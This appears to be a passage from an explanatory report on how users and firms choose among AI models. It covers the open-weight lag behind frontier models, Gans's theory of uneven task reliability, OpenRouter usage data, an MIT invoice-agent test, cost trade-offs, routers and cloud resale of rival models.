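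Epoch's two figures are fairer to compare, because Epoch calculated them in similar ways. They are still from different dates, and the general figure is an average over several months, while the cybersecurity figure is for one model.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own cybersecurity tests and estimated that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The lower end of the newer range matches Epoch's general figure. The lag is probably longer in cybersecurity than overall, but the evidence is too mixed to show by how much.

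Lags in months also depend on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that the average gap of four months equaled eight ECI points, or two points a month. If the leaders had improved half as fast, the same eight-point gap would have been a lag of eight months.

Gaps in points are no more reliable, because they depend on the tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 with the move to version 5. The gap also varies from one test to another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 32 overall and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, but on FrontierCode 2.0 DeepSeek scored 28% and Argon 25.7%, a lead of only about three tasks out of 132.

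For safety, the lag between closed and open-weight models in the dangerous domain matters more than the general lag. Once a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, the lag in that domain is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that does the same. If defenders relied on the general figure of three months when the lag in that domain was six, they might rush out weak protections. Overestimating the lag would be worse, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

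## How users choose models and how labs respond

Users usually know a model's reputation but not how reliable it will be on their next task. On one large platform, most accounts have tried models from several companies, yet most applications rely on a single model in any given month. Price would still be a reason to use several models even if one were best at everything. AI companies mostly respond by offering several models at different prices, while cloud companies also sell their rivals' models.

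### Knowing the average but not the task

Gans describes a user who knows an AI system's average quality but can't tell how reliable it is on the task at hand. His theory makes four main assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
- The correct answer is a number that wanders at random along the line, so distant tasks tend to have more different answers.
- The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points, λ of them per unit of length on average, and estimates the answers in between.
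- The user can't see where those points are.

If a task is a distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is:

error = ab / (a + b)

The error in the middle of a gap is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 when the gap has length 8, but only 0.5 when it has length 2.

The user gains 1 − error/q by using the AI and nothing by working without it, where q is the user's tolerance for error. This tolerance might be high for a rough draft and low for a contract. Long gaps contain more tasks than short ones, so the average error that users encounter is 1/(3λ). A user who can't tell the safe tasks from the risky ones should adopt the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

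A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would show an average error of 1/(6λ), half the true figure. If λ is 1, the benchmark would show 0.17, while the true average is 0.33. A company with a q of 0.25 that relied on the benchmark would buy the AI, and its staff would be worse off on average for using it.

Doubling the density of known points halves the average error, but the gaps between them remain just as uneven relative to their average length. Gans suggests this is why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

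A user who could see the likely error on each task would use the AI only where the error was below q, and would gain something no matter how poor the AI's average performance was. This knowledge is most valuable when the AI is almost good enough to trust without it. Gans concludes that human review is also most valuable then, provided it costs less than the errors it prevents.

### When a better average leaves the user worse off

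In the basic theory, a user who can't tell tasks apart should always prefer the AI with the lower average error. That changes if large errors do disproportionate damage, as they might in law or medicine. Gans adds a term for this:

gain = 1 − error/q − φ(error/q)²

A larger φ means a larger penalty for big errors. Suppose φ is 1 and a user is choosing between two hypothetical models. Model J makes no error on 80% of tasks and an error of 2 on the rest, so its average error is 0.4. Model K makes an error of 0.6 on every task.

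| Tolerance for error (q) | Average gain with Model J | Average gain with Model K |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

Model J has the better average, and the most tolerant user should choose it. But the least tolerant user would gain slightly from K and would be better off with no model than with J. The two models are equally good when q is 2.2, which is the difference between their average squared errors (0.80 − 0.36) divided by the difference between their average errors (0.6 − 0.4).

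If the least tolerant user knew in advance which fifth of the tasks J would fail, J would be worth 0.80, because the user could do those tasks without J. Using K for those tasks would raise the total value only to 0.81. With these numbers, knowing where one model fails is worth far more than having a second model.

### Learning where a model fails

Users can find a model's weak spots by checking its answers, but this is slow when many features of a task affect reliability. Gans derives an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains if the user always tests the kind of task they know least about. If reliability varies fairly smoothly from task to task (a smoothness of 1.5 in one of his formulas), halving that limit takes about 2.5 times as many checks when one feature matters and about 20 times as many when ten do. Because this is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, some users could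 learn faster, although Gans calls the result a speed limit.

Cautious users face another problem, which Gans calls the "abstention trap". Suppose an accountant stops using AI for tax questions after some bad answers. If the next version is good at tax, the accountant will never find out or benefit, because they will use it only for other tasks.

This part of the theory assumes that a new version is never worse than the old one at any task, but real upgrades sometimes are. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of office work and customer support. A cautious user may have good reason to recheck even the tasks that were safe to give the old version, so switching may take more work than the theory implies. Gans offers no data on how users behave, so his results show what could happen, not how often it does.

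### How many models people use

The best public data on how users choose models come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to more than four hundred models through one account. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analysed OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of users used models from at least two providers.

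The first figure overstates how much people mix models, because each version counts as a separate model. A customer who used only Claude could reach five by moving from one version to the next. The second figure is better evidence, but OpenRouter is designed to make it easy to use several companies' models, so people who want only one company's models have less reason to join. The platform handles about 2% of the world's language model use, and Borri and colleagues say its customers are probably more sophisticated than most.

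Most applications on OpenRouter, by contrast, used only one model in April 2026. The share using two or more was 35.8%, down from 38.3% in 2025. The account figures cover more than two years and the application figures cover one month, so both can be true. A developer might try several models and then settle on one for each product.

The same records give only a rough idea of how often customers switch, because they don't distinguish people who switched from people who stopped. Among accounts that tried one of five leading providers, between 41% and 58% used that provider again within twelve weeks. Only 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week, with Anthropic keeping the most and Meta the fewest. Many of the rest had probably tried a model once out of curiosity.

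On average, 35% of the ten models on which customers spent the most were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% for companies. Customers on the platform therefore seem to change models much more readily than they change companies.

Their spending has also become more concentrated. In January 2024, it was about as concentrated as an even split among five companies. By April 2026, it was about as concentrated as an even split among three.

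### Different models for different tasks

Some of OpenRouter's customers choose models by task. *State of AI* (2026) is a study of usage up to late 2025 by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both have an interest here because OpenRouter earns money when customers use many models and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. The study found that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period. Google's share was about 15%, and OpenAI's rose from about 2% to 8%.

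Claude's lead fits its record on software benchmarks, but the data cover only part of the market. They omit programmers who pay OpenAI directly, for example, and the comparison excludes xAI's models because the company offered them for free for part of the period.

Role-play, which includes interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, made up about half of the use of open-weight models. Closed models handled around 70% of role-play in May 2025 but 42% by late that year. The study suggests that customers like open-weight models for role-play partly because these models have fewer content filters. If so, customers are choosing based more on what companies allow their models to write than on how well the models write it.

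### When one model is enough

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He uses Opus for most things and keeps Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. He also thinks people who don't use AI on a large scale gain more from not having to think about which model to use than from choosing perfectly.

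This is one writer's opinion, but it is consistent with benchmark results, in which the leading models often have similar scores. If two models answer nine requests in ten equally well, a user may take a long time to notice any difference.

Professional testers also had trouble telling which model they were getting when Anthropic's safety system passed some of Claude Fable 5's requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI. This is only weak evidence that the two models seem alike, because the testers were trying to measure Fable, not to compare unlabelled answers from each model.

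### An invoice test in which the premium models came last

A more capable model can also do worse on a particular job, or at least appear to. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes a test by Rui Yang Teo and a co-author at MIT. They built a system of AI agents that was meant to investigate errors in supplier invoices and correct them, or refer them to a person if it could not. MIT's profile of Teo describes the work as a master's project with a Fortune 100 healthcare company.

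The researchers ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The premium combination paired the strongest reasoning model available with a premium model for reading the documents. It resolved 91% of the invoices without human help, compared with 95% for a budget combination and 100% for a mid-priced one. Every failure occurred in detecting duplicate invoices, where the system had to weigh five competing rules. Teo writes that the most capable model hedged on borderline cases that a simpler model flagged.

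Of the 44 invoices, the premium combination failed on four, the budget one on two and the mid-priced one on none. Even the largest gap, between the premium and mid-priced combinations, could be luck. If they were equally good, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that the same one was right on all four invoices where they differed. The mid-priced combination's perfect score doesn't prove that it is reliable either, because a system that fails on 6.6% of invoices would get all 44 right one time in twenty.

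Each score measures a reasoning model and a document reader working together, so the premium combination's lower score doesn't by itself show that stronger reasoning was the cause. The scores also count any invoice referred to a person as a failure. An unnecessary referral usually costs a company much less than paying the same bill twice, so a cautious model could score worse and still be the safer choice.

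In the same test, when the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but paired it with a cheaper document reader, the system used about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up messier text. A buyer who compared the price of each model separately would have missed this increase.

Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and that the invoice errors were clearly defined, unlike the ambiguous cases people find hardest. The test is a reason to try several models on one's own work before paying for the most expensive one, but it is not good evidence that the strongest models are generally worse at routine tasks.

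### Cost as a separate reason

Even if one model were the best at every task, many firms would still use others, because they don't need the best answer to every request. On OpenRouter, open-weight models processed 48% of the text in April 2026 but accounted for 15% of the spending, so their tokens cost on average about a fifth as much as those from closed models.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks, Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work, and Haiku 5.5 for simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting messages. The company reserves Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, for the hardest projects. Customers can pay double to make Fable 2.5 times as fast.

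However, moving down a tier can occasionally improve the result as well as cost less. Opus 5.5, the lower-tier model, scores higher than Fable 5.2 on two tests in which judges rate finished office work, and Mowshowitz finds it better at editing.

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, shows how far price and quality can diverge. Amazon (2026) tested it on private coding tasks from the company's own businesses and on public benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed:

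| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Ergo is slightly ahead of Opus on one test, 20 points behind on Amazon's private test and 40 points behind on a third. Amazon regards the private test as the most objective because it kept the tasks out of Ergo's training. A company writing a test could easily favour its own model, so Ergo's 20-point deficit on the private test is more convincing than a 20-point lead would have been.

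Ergo achieved 65% at a tenth of the cost of Opus, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task on an internal software test, according to 金's *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (2026). If both figures describe the same test, Opus cost about $14 per task.

Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. Opus costs $12.69 more per task but fails about 19.9 fewer tasks per hundred, so avoiding one failure costs about $64 extra ($12.69 / 0.199). Ergo is cheaper overall if a programmer can notice and repair a failed task for less than that, but Opus is cheaper if a typical failure takes a well-paid programmer several hours to fix.

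A firm could also try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. If automatic tests caught every failure, this would cost about $6.30 per task and solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. For work that no program can check, someone would have to read every answer, which could easily cost more than the firm would save.

Any such calculation soon goes out of date because prices fall quickly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than Fable 5.1, which it replaced.

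### Routers and model families

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to take the choice of model away from ChatGPT users. A router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored a menu of modes and brought back the older GPT-4o for paying customers. In December 2025, it stopped routing messages for people on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. They got the fast model by default and had to select the reasoning model themselves.

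OpenAI's router addressed price and waiting time more than uneven ability. It could avoid using a long, expensive chain of reasoning on a simple question, but it chose only among OpenAI's models, so it could not send a programming task to Claude even if Claude was better at it. Even routers that can choose among rival companies' models have improved accuracy by only a few percentage points over the best single model.

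Families such as Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable are also mainly a response to price and speed. The customer chooses the model, and may know things that a router can't detect from the request, such as how serious an error would be. But the customer has to learn the strengths of several models, and learn them again when new versions arrive.

Anthropic also routes some Fable requests to an older model, but it does this for safety. The user may get a weaker answer than Fable would have given.

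### Versions tuned to a customer's data

A developer can respond to uneven ability more directly by training a version for the customer's field. Amazon sells Nova Forge, a service that lets companies start from partly trained copies of its Nova models and train them further on a mix of their own documents and data that Amazon has selected.

Amazon defends this approach by arguing that companies that train an open-weight model further usually lack the original training data, so the model may lose basic skills such as following instructions. The danger is real, since training on one skill has damaged others in several experiments. But Amazon is describing its own product, and a tuned model can still fall behind the next general-purpose model, as specialised models for programming and medicine have done.

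Nova Forge mainly addresses gaps in a general model's knowledge of one company's work. It does little to reduce supply risk, because a customer that builds its own version of Nova becomes more dependent on Amazon.

### Selling rivals' models

Cloud companies can profit from uneven models without having the best one. Amazon sells access to other companies' models alongside its own, and its chief executive Andy Jassy said in 2024 that he wanted to give customers a variety to choose from. Fortune (2024) reported that many of Amazon's own developers were using Claude at the time.

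Amazon also has a financial reason to offer Claude. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, which in return promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amazon therefore makes money whether customers prefer Claude or Nova, though in different ways. Its stake in Anthropic protects it if its own model is weaker, but doesn't make its advice to customers neutral.

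A service that offers several companies' models addresses all three problems for customers. They can use Claude for programming and a cheaper model for sorting messages, and they can switch models if one becomes unavailable. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026. Some testers had already refused to give it their private questions because of Anthropic's new policy on keeping customers' data. A firm with similar concerns might need a second supplier even if it thought Fable was the best model for every task.

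A firm that switches to another model billed through the same cloud company still has to adapt its instructions, repeat its tests and learn where the new model fails. It can switch much faster if it has already tried that model on its own work. Either way, it still depends on the cloud company, which could raise its prices or drop a model.

Open-weight models offer stronger protection, because a customer that has downloaded Ergo can keep running it whatever Amazon does later. But the customer has to provide the computers and may get weaker results on difficult work.
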